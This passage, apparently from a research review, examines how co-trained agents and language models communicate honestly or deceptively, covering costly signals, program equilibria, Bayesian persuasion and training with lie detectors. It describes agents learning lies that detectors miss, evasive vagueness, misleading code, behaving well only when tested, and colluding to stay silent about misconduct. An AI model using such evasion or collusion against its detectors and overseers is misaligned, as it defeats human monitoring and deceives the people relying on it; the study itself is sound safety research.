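The argument also fails if some sellers have no report. Buyers can't tell a seller without evidence from one that is hiding a bad score. Let *e* be the share of sellers that have a report and *t* the score below which they hide it. The silent group then consists of 1 − *e* sellers without reports, whose items average 0.5, and *e* × *t* sellers hiding reports, whose items average *t*/2. A seller exactly at the cutoff is indifferent, so the buyers' estimate for the silent group must equal *t*:

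*t* = [(1 − *e*)/2 + *et*²/2] / [(1 − *e*) + *et*].

| Sellers that have a report | Share of them that hide it |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 95% | 18% |
| 90% | 24% |
| 80% | 31% |
| 50% | 41% |

Even if only one seller in ten lacks a report, about a quarter of the sellers who have one can hide it. This hurts the honest sellers without reports, because buyers pay them only 2.4 for items worth 5 on average.

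Reports may also cost money. If showing one costs 1, a seller with a score of *t* gains 10*t* − 1 by showing it, compared with 5*t* by keeping quiet, so sellers below 0.2 keep quiet. At a cost of 3, sellers below 0.6 do. In this example, the reports only redistribute money among sellers, because the average item is worth 5 either way. At a cost of 1, four fifths of sellers pay to show a report so that buyers don't mistake them for the rest, and the average income falls from 5 to 4.2. The reports would be worth their cost only if they also led to better decisions, such as not trading the worst items.

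### When the receiver pays for the check

Sometimes the buyer has to pay for the check. Suppose that in the original market, where an item is good or bad and costs 6, the buyer can pay 1 to test an item before buying it, and a seller caught lying loses the sale and pays a fine of 12. If sellers never lied, buyers would gain nothing from testing and would stop, which would make lying profitable again.

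At equilibrium, one "good" claim in six is false. An untested false claim costs the buyer 6, so testing a claim saves 1 on average, which equals the price of the test. Sellers produce this rate by describing a fifth of their bad items as good. Buyers test a third of the "good" claims, so a lying seller gains 6 two thirds of the time and loses 12 one third of the time, for an average of zero.

Doubling the fine to 24 would not reduce lying in this equilibrium, because buyers would test only a fifth of the claims. Sellers would still misdescribe a fifth of their bad items. Halving the cost of a test would reduce that share to one in eleven. Co-trained agents might also cycle around the equilibrium instead of settling at it. With the original fine, a designer could prevent both the lying and the cycling by testing at a fixed rate above one third, but would have to keep paying for the tests after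 the lying had stopped.

A program can sometimes check every message before the agent sends it. *PRIME* (2026) tested this on single language-model agents that gathered evidence and stated conclusions. Telling the agents to verify their conclusions and giving them more information left the rate of unsupported conclusions between about 20% and 27%. Adding a rule that blocked conclusions without the required evidence reduced the rate to zero. An unsupported conclusion may be an honest mistake, and these agents had no partner to deceive, so the result is better evidence about the check than about the agents' inclination to lie.

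Receivers also need to respond sensibly when a check succeeds. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) measured how much ten language models disclosed after a security assurance, given either as plain text or with verified evidence. The evidence led seven models to disclose more and three to disclose less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more than doubled its disclosure, while GPT-4o sharply reduced its own. Training might correct such responses, but an honest sender can't assume that proof will persuade every receiver.

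### What makes a costly signal honest

A costly signal can work even if the receiver never learns whether the claim was true. The signal has to be affordable for an honest sender and too expensive for a dishonest one. Let *g* be what the sender gains when the receiver believes the message, and *c* the cost of sending it. Honesty requires

*c* < *g* for an honest sender, and *c* > *g* for a dishonest one.

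For example, suppose the seller in the market can put an item through a stress test. A good item passes at a cost of 1, but a bad one passes only after temporary repairs that bring the cost to 8. If the buyer buys only tested items, the seller earns 6 − 1 = 5 from testing a good item and 6 − 8 = −2 from testing a bad one, so it tests only the good ones. Since half of the items are good, it averages 2.5 per item, compared with 3 if it were honest and the buyer trusted it without a test.

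The same fee for both kinds of item would not work in this market. The seller would pay a fee of 5 for every item, so the buyer would learn nothing. The seller would never pay a fee of 7.

The honest seller doesn't have to pay much, because the cost of cheating is what deters lying. Suppose the seller leaves a deposit of 11 that it loses if an inspector later finds that it lied. If the inspector catches 60% of lies, a liar expects to lose 6.6, more than the 6 it gains by lying. An honest seller loses the deposit only if the inspector wrongly accuses it. If that happens 5% of the time, honesty costs an average of 0.55 per sale, about half as much as the stress test. If it never happened, honesty would cost nothing.

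Biologists have argued for decades about whether signals must be costly to be honest, as Zahavi's handicap principle holds. *How online misinformation works* (2025) repeats the usual example, the peacock's tail. A large tail takes energy to maintain and attracts predators, so only a fit peacock can survive with one.

*Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) constructed versions of two standard signalling models in which honest signals cost nothing, even though the sender's and receiver's interests conflicted. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) generalised the result. In the simpler version of its model, a sender's payoff is *B*(*z*) + *T*(*z*), where *z* is the amount it receives from the other agent, *B* is the benefit of receiving it, and *T* is the effect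 on the sender of the signal needed to obtain it. Honesty is the sender's best choice only if this total peaks at the amount an honest signal brings. At that amount, *T* must fall exactly as fast as *B* rises, and the total must curve downwards. Neither condition restricts the value of *T* at that point, so an honest signal can cost a lot, cost nothing or even benefit its sender.

Supporters of the handicap principle often cite a model by Grafen as proof. *The Handicap Principle*, a critical history of the idea, argues that his equations concern only marginal costs (the extra cost of a slightly stronger signal) and don't show that honest signals must be costly. A designer who wants honest agents therefore has no reason to make every message costly.

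In *Information-theoretic models of deception*, Kopp, Korb and Mills (2018) simulated evolving populations that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Whether deceivers could establish themselves depended strongly on how much each deception cost them. The mix of strategies changed through selection, not through individual agents learning.

The essay *Communication Requires Common Interests or Differential Signal Costs* suggests that sanctions work better for verifiable claims, and that communication on more contentious matters may have to rely on costly signals. In the market, a stress test doesn't require an inspector, unlike a deposit.

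### Learners in the Sir Philip Sidney game

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025), in *Maynard Smith revisited*, tested costly signals on co-trained agents using the Sir Philip Sidney game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith designed to show how honest signalling can evolve. A donor has water. A beneficiary knows whether it is thirsty and can send a costly signal. The donor then gives the water or keeps it.

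The donor's chance of survival is 1 if it keeps the water and *U* if it gives it away. The beneficiary is certain to survive if it gets the water. Otherwise, its chance is 0 if it is thirsty and *V* if it isn't. Signalling reduces the beneficiary's chance by a fraction *c*. Each agent's reward is its own chance of survival plus *r* times the other's, where *r* is how closely they are related, so in machine-learning terms the agents partly share a reward. Maynard Smith argued that, under certain conditions, thirsty beneficiaries would signal, others would not, and donors would give only in response to a signal.

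Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi let the beneficiary send a weak signal costing 0.25 or a strong one costing 0.75. Pairs of Q-learners played 500 rounds, acting at random for the first 50. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times for each setting. The table shows the most common behaviour with the best learning settings.

| *r* | *V* | *U* | Beneficiary never signals | Donor's usual behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
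| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 83.3% of runs | Always keeps (97.1%) |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 46.1% of runs | Always gives (94.6%) |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 82.4% of runs | Always gives (48.2%) |

Honest signalling was not the main outcome in any setting. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi conclude that the game provides no incentive for it, a stronger claim than the experiment can support. In each run, the beneficiary was either always thirsty or never thirsty, so signals could not convey any information. The learning rule, as the paper describes it, also based each choice on both agents' previous actions, so it is unclear whether donors could respond to the current signal at all.

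The chosen payoffs would probably have ruled out honest signalling anyway, because knowing the partner's need would never have changed the donor's best choice. In the first setting, a donor that knew its partner was thirsty would score 0.7 by giving water and 1 by keeping it. In the other two, the donor does better by giving even to a partner that isn't thirsty. In the third, it scores 1.85 by giving and about 1.68 by keeping.

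A fairer test would vary the need between rounds and use payoffs that make the information useful. With *r* at 0.5 and *U* and *V* both at 0.8, a weak signal meets the costly-signal condition:

| | Signals and receives water | Stays silent and receives none |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty beneficiary | 1.15 | 0.5 |
| Beneficiary that isn't thirsty | 1.15 | 1.3 |

If its partner signalled only when thirsty, the donor would also do best to give water only in response to a signal. It would score 1.175 by giving water to a thirsty partner that signalled, compared with 1 by refusing. When its partner was silent and not thirsty, it would score 1.4 by keeping the water and 1.3 by giving it. Honest signalling would therefore be an equilibrium, though learners might still fail to reach it, as they fail to reach cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

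### Free signals between opponents

Costless signals can carry some information even when the agents' preferences are opposed. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, searched for equilibria in randomly generated games with costless signals. Each game had three equally likely states, three signals and three actions. They measured common interest by how similarly the sender and receiver ranked the actions in each state, and examined 1,500 games at each level of common interest. The share of games in which a receiver could use informative signals at equilibrium rose steadily with common interest. This was possible in a few games even when the two agents ranked the actions in exactly opposite orders in every state.

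They constructed a simple example of this kind. In each cell, the sender's payoff comes first and the receiver's second.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 5, 5 | 2, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Action 2 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 0 |
| Action 3 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 0, 3 |

In one equilibrium, the sender sends X in state 1 and Y in state 3, and chooses between them at random in state 2. The receiver responds to X with action 1, and to Y with action 2 two thirds of the time and action 3 otherwise. In state 1 the receiver would prefer action 3, but X might also mean state 2, where action 3 would earn it nothing. The sender's ambiguity therefore leads the receiver to choose action 1, a compromise that both find almost as good as their best outcome. The receiver's actions carry 0.67 bits of information about the state, out of a possible 1.58.

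But neither agent benefits from this exchange. The sender averages 3 and the receiver 3.33, the same as they would earn if the receiver ignored every message and always chose action 1, so a learning receiver would gain no reward by staying at this equilibrium. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez acknowledge that some of their examples are this fragile and others less so. They don't claim that informative equilibria exist in games where one agent's gain is always the other's loss. Their search involved no learning and may have missed some equilibria.

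### Deception in the claims left unchecked

A seller may be able to prove an item's age but not whether another buyer is about to make an offer. If training penalises only false claims about age, it will still reinforce any false claim about a rival buyer that leads to a sale. Checking age may even make the buyer more likely to believe those claims, if the buyer learns to trust the seller because what it says about age is always true.

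Agents can also evade these constraints with vague language. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied language-model agents playing Among Us, a game in which players try to identify the impostors in their group. Deceivers who lied outright or stayed silent tended to do worse, while evasive statements made little difference. The paper's interpretation is that vagueness is a low-risk way to stay credible under suspicion. The agents were not trained on these results, but reinforcement learning could turn a small advantage for vagueness into a habit.

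Tougher penalties may not solve this, because language is imprecise. *Truth and Deception* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the available language can't fully express what a sender knows. In the model, raising the penalties for dishonesty reduces the sender's bias but also makes the sender pass on more of the language's imprecision. For example, a seller that fears a fine may choose the label that is easiest to defend, even when another would give the buyer a better idea of the item.

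Receivers could instead ignore every claim they can't check, but they would then miss true warnings, such as one about a fault only the sender has seen.

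## Letting partners inspect an agent's policy

A receiver that can't check a message may still be able to check the sender's policy. Policy transparency gives partners access to an agent's policy, or to a reliable prediction of it, before they act. If a buyer can see that a seller's policy is to promise delivery and then sell to whoever offers more, the promise won't mislead the buyer. Most research on this uses mathematical models and small hand-written programs. In one experiment, two transparent agents learned together, and in more recent work, language models wrote programs for each other to read.

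### What a partner can see

A designer can reveal a policy in several forms. If the policy is an ordinary program, partners can read its source code, which determines what the agent does in every situation it might meet. If it is a neural network, the designer can share the weights, which contain the same information in a form that people can't read directly. Partners can also test a copy of the agent on inputs they choose. A forecast of the agent's behavior reveals the least. For example, a trading platform might run the agent privately and tell the buyer only that it has a 90% chance of delivering.

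Seeing a completed action is much less useful than inspecting the policy. The partner sees the action too late to change its own choice in that round, and learns what the agent does in only one situation. The Learned Deviator in the Diplomacy experiments had an almost perfect record until it broke a contract. A partner that could read the Deviator's two thresholds would have known from the start when it would break one.

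### Programs that read each other

Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each earns 30 if both cooperate and 10 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 40 and its victim earns 0. If an agent cooperates with probability *p* and its partner with probability *q*, the agent's average payoff is

10 + 30*q* − 10*p*.

An agent that cooperates always loses 10, and its partner gains 30. Each agent therefore does better by defecting, whatever the two have promised, and there is no later round in which to punish a broken promise.

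In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version in which each player submits a program that reads the other's source code before acting. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player can gain by submitting a different one. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes Tennenholtz's example, a program that cooperates if its opponent is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each earns 30. If one player switches to any other program, its opponent defects and it earns at most 10.

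This solution breaks easily. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that if two groups write slightly different versions of the program, the versions defect against each other. Renaming a single variable would be enough to cause this. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, as it does in repeated play, so transparency makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

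### How to stop an endless simulation

A more robust program would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. It could run the opponent's program and copy its choice, but if both programs do this, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, and neither produces an answer.

Oesterheld's ε-grounded Fair Bot solves this by cooperating, with a small probability ε, without running its opponent. Otherwise, it runs its opponent and makes the same choice. When two of these programs play each other, each run starts another until one cooperates without running its opponent. The program that ran it then cooperates too, and so on back to the original program, so both players always cooperate.

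Suppose a player replaces its Fair Bot with a program that cooperates with probability *p*. The other player's Fair Bot then cooperates with probability *q* = ε + (1 − ε)*p*. Under the payoff formula, always cooperating earns the player 30(1 − ε) − 10 more than never cooperating, which is positive if ε is below two thirds. With ε at 0.001, always defecting earns 10.03 and always cooperating earns 30. A pair of Fair Bots is therefore an equilibrium, as Oesterheld notes in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022).

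A small ε makes the program hard to exploit but slow. Two Fair Bots need 1/ε nested runs on average, or 1,000 in this example. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* also lists long run times among the method's problems. With three players, each program has to run two others, each of which runs two more, and the total can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by having each program draw a random number of steps and give the copies it runs a smaller number. Their method works best if all the programs share a source of random numbers.

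Programs can also use proofs instead of simulations. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) proposes a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. A theorem in mathematical logic shows that two such programs will find the proofs they need if they can search long enough, even though each needs a proof about the other's search. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) verifies this with proof-checking software. It also shows that no opponent can exploit the program, because the program cooperates only after proving that the opponent will too.

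### Two transparent learners

People wrote all of these programs. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, tested whether learning agents would find similar policies by themselves. Two reinforcement learners played the single-round prisoner's dilemma above and updated their policies after every round. Four probabilities made up each policy:

- the probability of looking at a prediction of the partner's action;
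- the probability of cooperating without looking;
- the probability of cooperating after predicting cooperation;
- the probability of cooperating after predicting defection.

At least 0.1% of the time, each agent had to act without inspecting its partner's policy, which prevented an endless regress of predictions about predictions. A formula gave the exact result of these nested predictions, so they contained no errors.

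Ordinary learners still ended up defecting. Hutter then used LOLA, the method described earlier in which an agent accounts for its partner's next learning step. Two LOLA learners averaged 28.8 out of 30 after 1,000 updates. When each assumed that its partner's steps were three times their real size, the average rose to 29.8. It fell to 23.9 when they assumed thirty times the real size, and when they assumed a tenth, they learned to defect.

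The payoff formula shows why neither transparency nor LOLA would have been enough alone. Without transparency, cooperating lowers the partner's payoff by 10 whatever the agent's policy is, so the agent can't influence what its partner learns. With transparency, the partner gains by cooperating with an agent that responds to predicted cooperation, but only a LOLA learner takes this effect on its partner into account.

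Ordinary learners couldn't even maintain existing cooperation. Hutter started some of them close to the Fair Bot, looking at the prediction 95% of the time and nearly always copying it. Their cooperation began to decline after a few hundred updates. An agent facing a near-Fair Bot does best to cooperate without looking, because its partner may copy any defection, even a simulated one. But once the agent looks less often, its partner has less reason to cooperate. Similarly, when buyers stop paying to test sellers' claims because every claim has been true, sellers have less reason to be truthful.

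The cooperation that LOLA learners reached was also slightly uneven. When the agents judged the size of each other's steps correctly, the higher-scoring agent in each pair scored about 0.5 more than its partner on average. It had learned to defect fairly often in the rare cases when it acted without looking, and its partner had learned to forgive.

Transparency helped much less in the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. The payoffs are the same as before, except that each driver loses 30 if both go straight. Hutter also tested SOS, a method related to LOLA. An SOS learner that assumed its partner's steps were three times their real size earned nearly 40 and left its partner with almost nothing. It stopped looking at its partner's policy and committed to going straight, and the partner saw this and swerved. Transparency can therefore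 make real threats more convincing, even though it makes bluffing harder. With simplified versions of LOLA and SOS, when each agent expected the other to give way, both often went straight.

This experiment provides direct evidence about co-trained agents, but only very simple ones. They sent no messages, so they could not lie. Each policy was four numbers, and each learner could calculate exactly how its partner's policy would change. We don't yet know whether the same combination would work for large networks that talk to each other.

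### Language models that read each other's code

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models read and write programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They cite Hutter's work as showing that transparent learners don't reach cooperation. This is true of the ordinary learners, but the LOLA learners did reach cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

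The researchers first gave models the code of 239 programs and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini answered correctly for 88% of the programs when the researchers hid the class names and removed the comments, and for 84% when they replaced every name with a meaningless string. The models did worse on programs that made random choices. The test is also fairly easy to game, since a program that cooperated for ten rounds and defected in the eleventh would count as cooperative.

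Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of Kimi K2 agents write programs to play against each other. They prompted some agents to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped, including in how they presented their code. Each program could read its opponent's code during play, and each agent saw its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. The pairs repeated this ten times per run, with ten runs for each pairing.

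A second model, GPT-4o, judged each program's purpose. Programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead a reader appeared regularly only among agents told to deceive. These agents exploited cooperative agents to some extent but did not do much better than their opponents overall. The programs also largely stopped reading the opponent's code after the first of the ten games and responded to the opponent's past moves instead, although the agents kept adapting their programs to what they had seen. The results show that code can itself be a misleading message, but they are weak evidence that readable code discourages deception, because the prompts determined which agents tried to deceive and no weights changed.

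*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of one another's programs. An approximate reading could be enough in some games. Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates whenever its partner is forecast to cooperate, and the forecast is equally accurate for cooperators and defectors. The partner then does better by cooperating if the forecast is right more than two thirds of the time. An accuracy of 84% would be enough, as long as partners didn't learn to write code that the forecaster misreads.

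Duclaux and colleagues studied partial information using eight hand-written programs. Each program received a probability for each of the eight possible opponents, and it cooperated if its opponent was likely enough to be one it would cooperate with. In simulated populations where successful programs became more common, cooperation appeared suddenly at a certain level of transparency. When programs required a probability of 50%, the signal had to remove about 14% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. When they required 80%, it had to remove 48%, and when they required certainty, it had to remove all of it. The sharp threshold partly depends on how Duclaux and colleagues treated a few pairings whose outcome they couldn't prove. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produced full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

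### Promises and private facts

A readable policy exposes lies about intentions. If a seller's program promises delivery on Tuesday but cancels whenever a better offer arrives, the buyer can see this before relying on the promise. The code would also help with cases like the dispute over Cicero, because it shows both what an agent plans to do and when it would change that plan.

Lies about private facts are harder to detect by inspecting a policy. A buyer who inspects the seller's policy in the original market can learn how often the seller calls a bad item "good", and so how much to trust its messages in general, but not whether the item now on sale is bad. Running a copy of the seller doesn't help, because the buyer would have to tell the copy what the seller saw. The seller can therefore take advantage of that general trust.

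*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, so she convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants every defendant convicted. He chooses a rule for what to report about guilty and innocent defendants, and the judge knows the rule.

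With no information, the judge would acquit everyone, and with full information she would convict 30%. The prosecutor does best with a rule that reports every guilty defendant as guilty, along with three in seven of the innocent ones. For 100 defendants, this gives:

| | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported as guilty | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Reported as innocent | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Half of the defendants reported as guilty are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The prosecutor secures convictions in 60% of cases even though the judge knows the rule and reasons correctly. The judge is right in 70 cases out of 100, no more often than if she had ignored the reports and acquitted everyone.

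In Kamenica and Gentzkow's story, the prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to conduct and reports its result honestly, so he tells no lies. An AI agent that knew who was innocent and followed the same rule would lie in 30% of its messages. It still wouldn't systematically mislead the judge, because she would correctly believe that a defendant reported as guilty has a 50% chance of being guilty. Transparency prevents deception here, but the judge doesn't learn everything the agent knows.

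The original market works the same way. A seller whose policy buyers can read does best to misdescribe two thirds of its bad items, the most that buyers will tolerate. It then earns 5 per item, while the buyers break even. Ordinary training pushed the seller past this point and trade collapsed. A seller bound to a published policy has a reason to stop at two thirds, but the buyers still gain nothing. They would do better to publish a policy of their own, under which they buy only from sellers who never misdescribe an item. The seller would then earn 3 by being honest and nothing otherwise.

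Requiring truthful messages doesn't necessarily produce more information either. According to a review by Kamenica (2019), a sender who can send only verifiable messages gets the same kind of outcome as the prosecutor when the sender publicly chooses how much to find out. The seller could order a crude inspection that passes every good item and two thirds of the bad ones, then truthfully report each result. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* argues that agents could reach better outcomes by combining commitments with disclosure of private information.

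In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) had language models play such games as senders and receivers, in scenarios such as recommendation letters and court cases. A search algorithm improved the agents' prompts while their weights stayed fixed. Li and colleagues report that the method reproduced the theory's results in the classic problems. The sender publicly committed to its strategy in these games, so the results do not show whether agents would keep to a published policy if they had a choice.

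### When the published policy is not the one that acts

Inspection is useful only if the agent follows the policy it shows. Economists have studied cases where this sometimes fails. In an experiment presented by Frechette (2017), a sender chooses a rule that the receiver sees, then can secretly revise it. The message follows the original rule only with a set probability. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a central bank sometimes issues its official report and sometimes says whatever the country's leader wants, and the reader can't tell which.

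Suppose the prosecutor follows his published rule in only 80% of his reports and reports every defendant in the other 20% as guilty. A judge who believes he always follows the rule will convict 68 of 100 defendants, 30 of whom are guilty. She is now deceived, because she thinks each convicted defendant has a 50% chance of being guilty when the true figure is 44%.

If she knows that the published rule doesn't govern the other 20% of reports, she will convict only if the rule is stricter and allows accusations against at most two in seven innocent defendants. If the rule governs fewer than four reports in seven, she won't convict under any rule. Doubts about a published policy therefore also hurt senders that would have followed it.

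Duclaux and colleagues prove a more general result about what they call undetectable deviations, where a player replaces its program with one that looks the same to its partner but takes any action the player wants. If each player can do this and neither randomises between programs, the only stable outcomes are those of the game without transparency, so in the prisoner's dilemma both players defect.

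Testing an agent is unreliable if the agent can tell a test from a real encounter, because it can then behave well only in the tests. Cooper and colleagues avoid this problem by designing programs that can't tell whether they are in a simulation.

During training, the designer controls both the agent and the copy that partners inspect, and so can make sure they match. This requires updating the copy whenever the agent learns, since an old copy may no longer predict what the agent does. After deployment, partners need a trusted party to confirm which weights are running. If the agent is a language model, they also need to know its instructions and memory, because a hidden prompt can change its behaviour without changing its weights.

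### Policies that are hard to read or easy to exploit

Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. A partner can simulate the network without understanding it, but simulation takes computing power and works only for inputs the partner can supply. Classifiers that read a network's internal activations may offer a partial view.

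An agent whose policy anyone can read may also be easy to exploit. Of the eight programs that Duclaux and colleagues studied, three exploited the one that always cooperates. In a market, a seller that could read a buyer's entire policy would learn the most the buyer would pay and charge that amount. A designer can limit this risk by revealing only the rules that determine what an agent says about the facts and when it breaks a promise, while keeping its price limits private.

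Greater transparency can also help agents collude against the designer. Duclaux and colleagues use the prisoner's dilemma partly as a model of collusion, in which two agents are supposed to report each other's misconduct but both do better if neither reports. If each can read the other's policy, each can verify that the other will stay silent. A designer might therefore let buyers and sellers read each other's policies but hide the policy of any agent that inspects them.

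## Penalties from lie detectors during training

A designer who can't read a neural network's policy may still be able to tell when the network is lying. A lie detector is a classifier that estimates from an agent's text or internal activations whether a message is deceptive. If training lowers the reward for flagged messages, the agent has a reason to be honest even when no other agent would notice the lie, but it also has a reason to find lies the detector misses. Most evidence on which of these happens comes from training a single language model, either on fixed conversations or with a partner that did not learn.

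### Building the detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, carried out the whole procedure on the small language model Llama 3.1 8B. Their dataset, DolusChat, contains about 65,000 short conversations in which an AI assistant is given several facts, such as a record of a fault, and someone asks about them. Each conversation comes with two answers, one truthful and one that contradicts the facts. Larger language models wrote both, so the researchers knew which was which. They reserved 5% of the conversations for the detector and 5% for the final test, and trained the model on the other 90%.

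The detector is a logistic regression, a simple classifier that converts the activations in the network's middle layer at the end of an answer into a probability that the answer is a lie. The designer chooses a threshold above which the detector flags an answer. A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more truthful answers. The true positive rate is the share of lies the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of truthful answers it flags.

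Suppose an agent sends 1,000 messages, 100 of them lies. A detector with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 80 lies and 9 truthful messages. Cundy and Gleave had to accept a false positive rate above 10% to catch more than 99% of lies. At rates of 99% and 10%, the detector would flag 99 lies and 90 truthful messages, so nearly half of the flagged messages would be truthful.

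The choice of training examples also affects what the detector learns to recognise. If every lie in the examples is unusually cheerful, for instance, the detector may learn to flag cheerfulness. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier detectors on models playing characters who contradict the facts, and found that how well a detector separated lying from unrelated features depended on which examples it was trained on.

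### Turning its verdicts into rewards

Cundy and Gleave assumed that a developer has two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers don't notice convincing lies and prefer them to the truth. Expensive labellers recognise and reject lies, but the developer can afford to show them only the answers that the lie detector flags. To simulate this, they gave an undetected lie a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. A truthful answer that the detector flagged still received 1, because the expensive labeller would recognise it as truthful.

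They converted the rewards into preferences between the two answers in each conversation. If the truthful answer has reward *R*ₜ and the lie has reward *R*ₗ, the label favours the lie with probability

e^*R*ₗ / (e^*R*ₗ + e^*R*ₜ).

An undetected lie is therefore the preferred answer 73% of the time, and a detected lie about 12% of the time. The paper gives 5% for detected lies, which doesn't match its formula. *Avoiding AI Deception*, a summary by the researchers' organisation, FAR.AI, reports that labels favour the truth over a detected lie 88% of the time, which is consistent with 12%.

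Cundy and Gleave then trained the model on these labels in two ways. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the other less likely. It is off-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers it didn't write. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is on-policy, so the model learns from its own attempts. A separate reward model is first trained on the labels to predict how good an answer is. The model in training then writes eight answers to each question, and GRPO makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The detector isn't used at this stage, so the model can learn what the detector misses only through the reward model.

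Both methods also limit how far the model can drift from a reference model, a copy saved before this stage of training. GRPO does this by subtracting a penalty, β × *D*, from the reward. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for its answers have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the reference model lies 10% of the time, so its odds of lying are 1 to 9, and an undetected lie gets 1 more reward than the truth. Under this penalty, the best policy's odds of lying are the reference model's odds times e^(1/β). The trained model then lies 23% of the time with β at 1, 45% at 0.5, and almost always at 0.1. The penalty therefore limits the shift towards lying without removing the incentive, and it helps only if the reference model is fairly honest.

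Finally, the designer has to check the trained model's answers against the facts, because the detector's count would leave out every lie it missed. Cundy and Gleave had GPT-4o compare new answers with the facts in each conversation. GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

### Honest models and evasive ones

The same procedure produced both honest and deceptive models, depending on the detector and the training method. The table compares the original model with three that Cundy and Gleave examined closely.

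| Training method | Detector's true positive rate | Share of answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | No detector | 22% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Models trained using GRPO with detectors that caught less than about 70% of lies gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time, and the detector used in training missed nearly all of those lies. With detectors that caught more than 80%, the models lied less than 25% of the time.

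A strong reference penalty could make up for a mediocre detector. With a true positive rate of about 68%, raising the penalty's weight, β, from 0 to 0.5 cut the deception rate from as much as 95% to about 25%. The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 91% of lies.

DPO models' deception rate rose gradually as the detector got worse. It stayed below 25% at what Cundy and Gleave call realistic true positive rates, and *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that it never exceeded 65%. This is probably because a DPO model sees only one lie and one truthful answer to each question, and can't try variations to find out which lies score well. It seems instead to learn roughly how often the labels favour lies overall. With a detector that catches 82% of lies, the labels favour the lie in 23% of pairs.

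The original model's deception rate was 22%, so a rate just under 25% would be no improvement. The GRPO model trained with a 95% detector clearly improved, while the one trained with a 57% detector became about four times as deceptive as before training. Part of that increase comes from the assumption that labellers prefer convincing lies, so the experiment doesn't show that a weak detector is worse than none.

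### Why catching most lies was not enough

Suppose the detector had the same chance *t* of catching every lie. A lie would then earn an average of

2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*.

Telling the truth receives a reward of 1, so honesty would have the higher expected reward once the detector caught more than a third of lies. But models trained with GRPO remained deceptive until it caught about 70%.

The calculation fails because a detector's misses follow a pattern, and a learner can favour the lies that fit the pattern. In an invented example, a detector catches 70% of lies overall but does much better on some than on others:

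| Kind of lie | Share of the agent's lies at first | Chance of detection | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect | 75% | 90% | −0.7 |
| Hard to detect | 25% | 10% | 1.7 |
| All lies | 100% | 70% | −0.1 |

An agent that told all kinds of lies indiscriminately would earn less reward than an honest one. But reinforcement learning strengthens each kind of behaviour according to its own reward, and hard-to-detect lies earn 0.7 more than the truth. Once the agent tells only those lies, the detector catches 10% of its lies instead of 70%, even though the detector hasn't changed. With these rewards, lying earns more than honesty if the agent can find any kind of lie that the detector catches less than a third of the time.

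By this reasoning, even a detector that catches 95% of lies should fail if the lies it misses have something in common. Cundy and Gleave suggest that such a detector worked anyway because the training data contained too few undetected lies for the reward model to learn what they shared. Across the 58,500 training conversations, a detector that catches 70% of lies would miss about 17,550, compared with about 2,925 for one that catches 95%.

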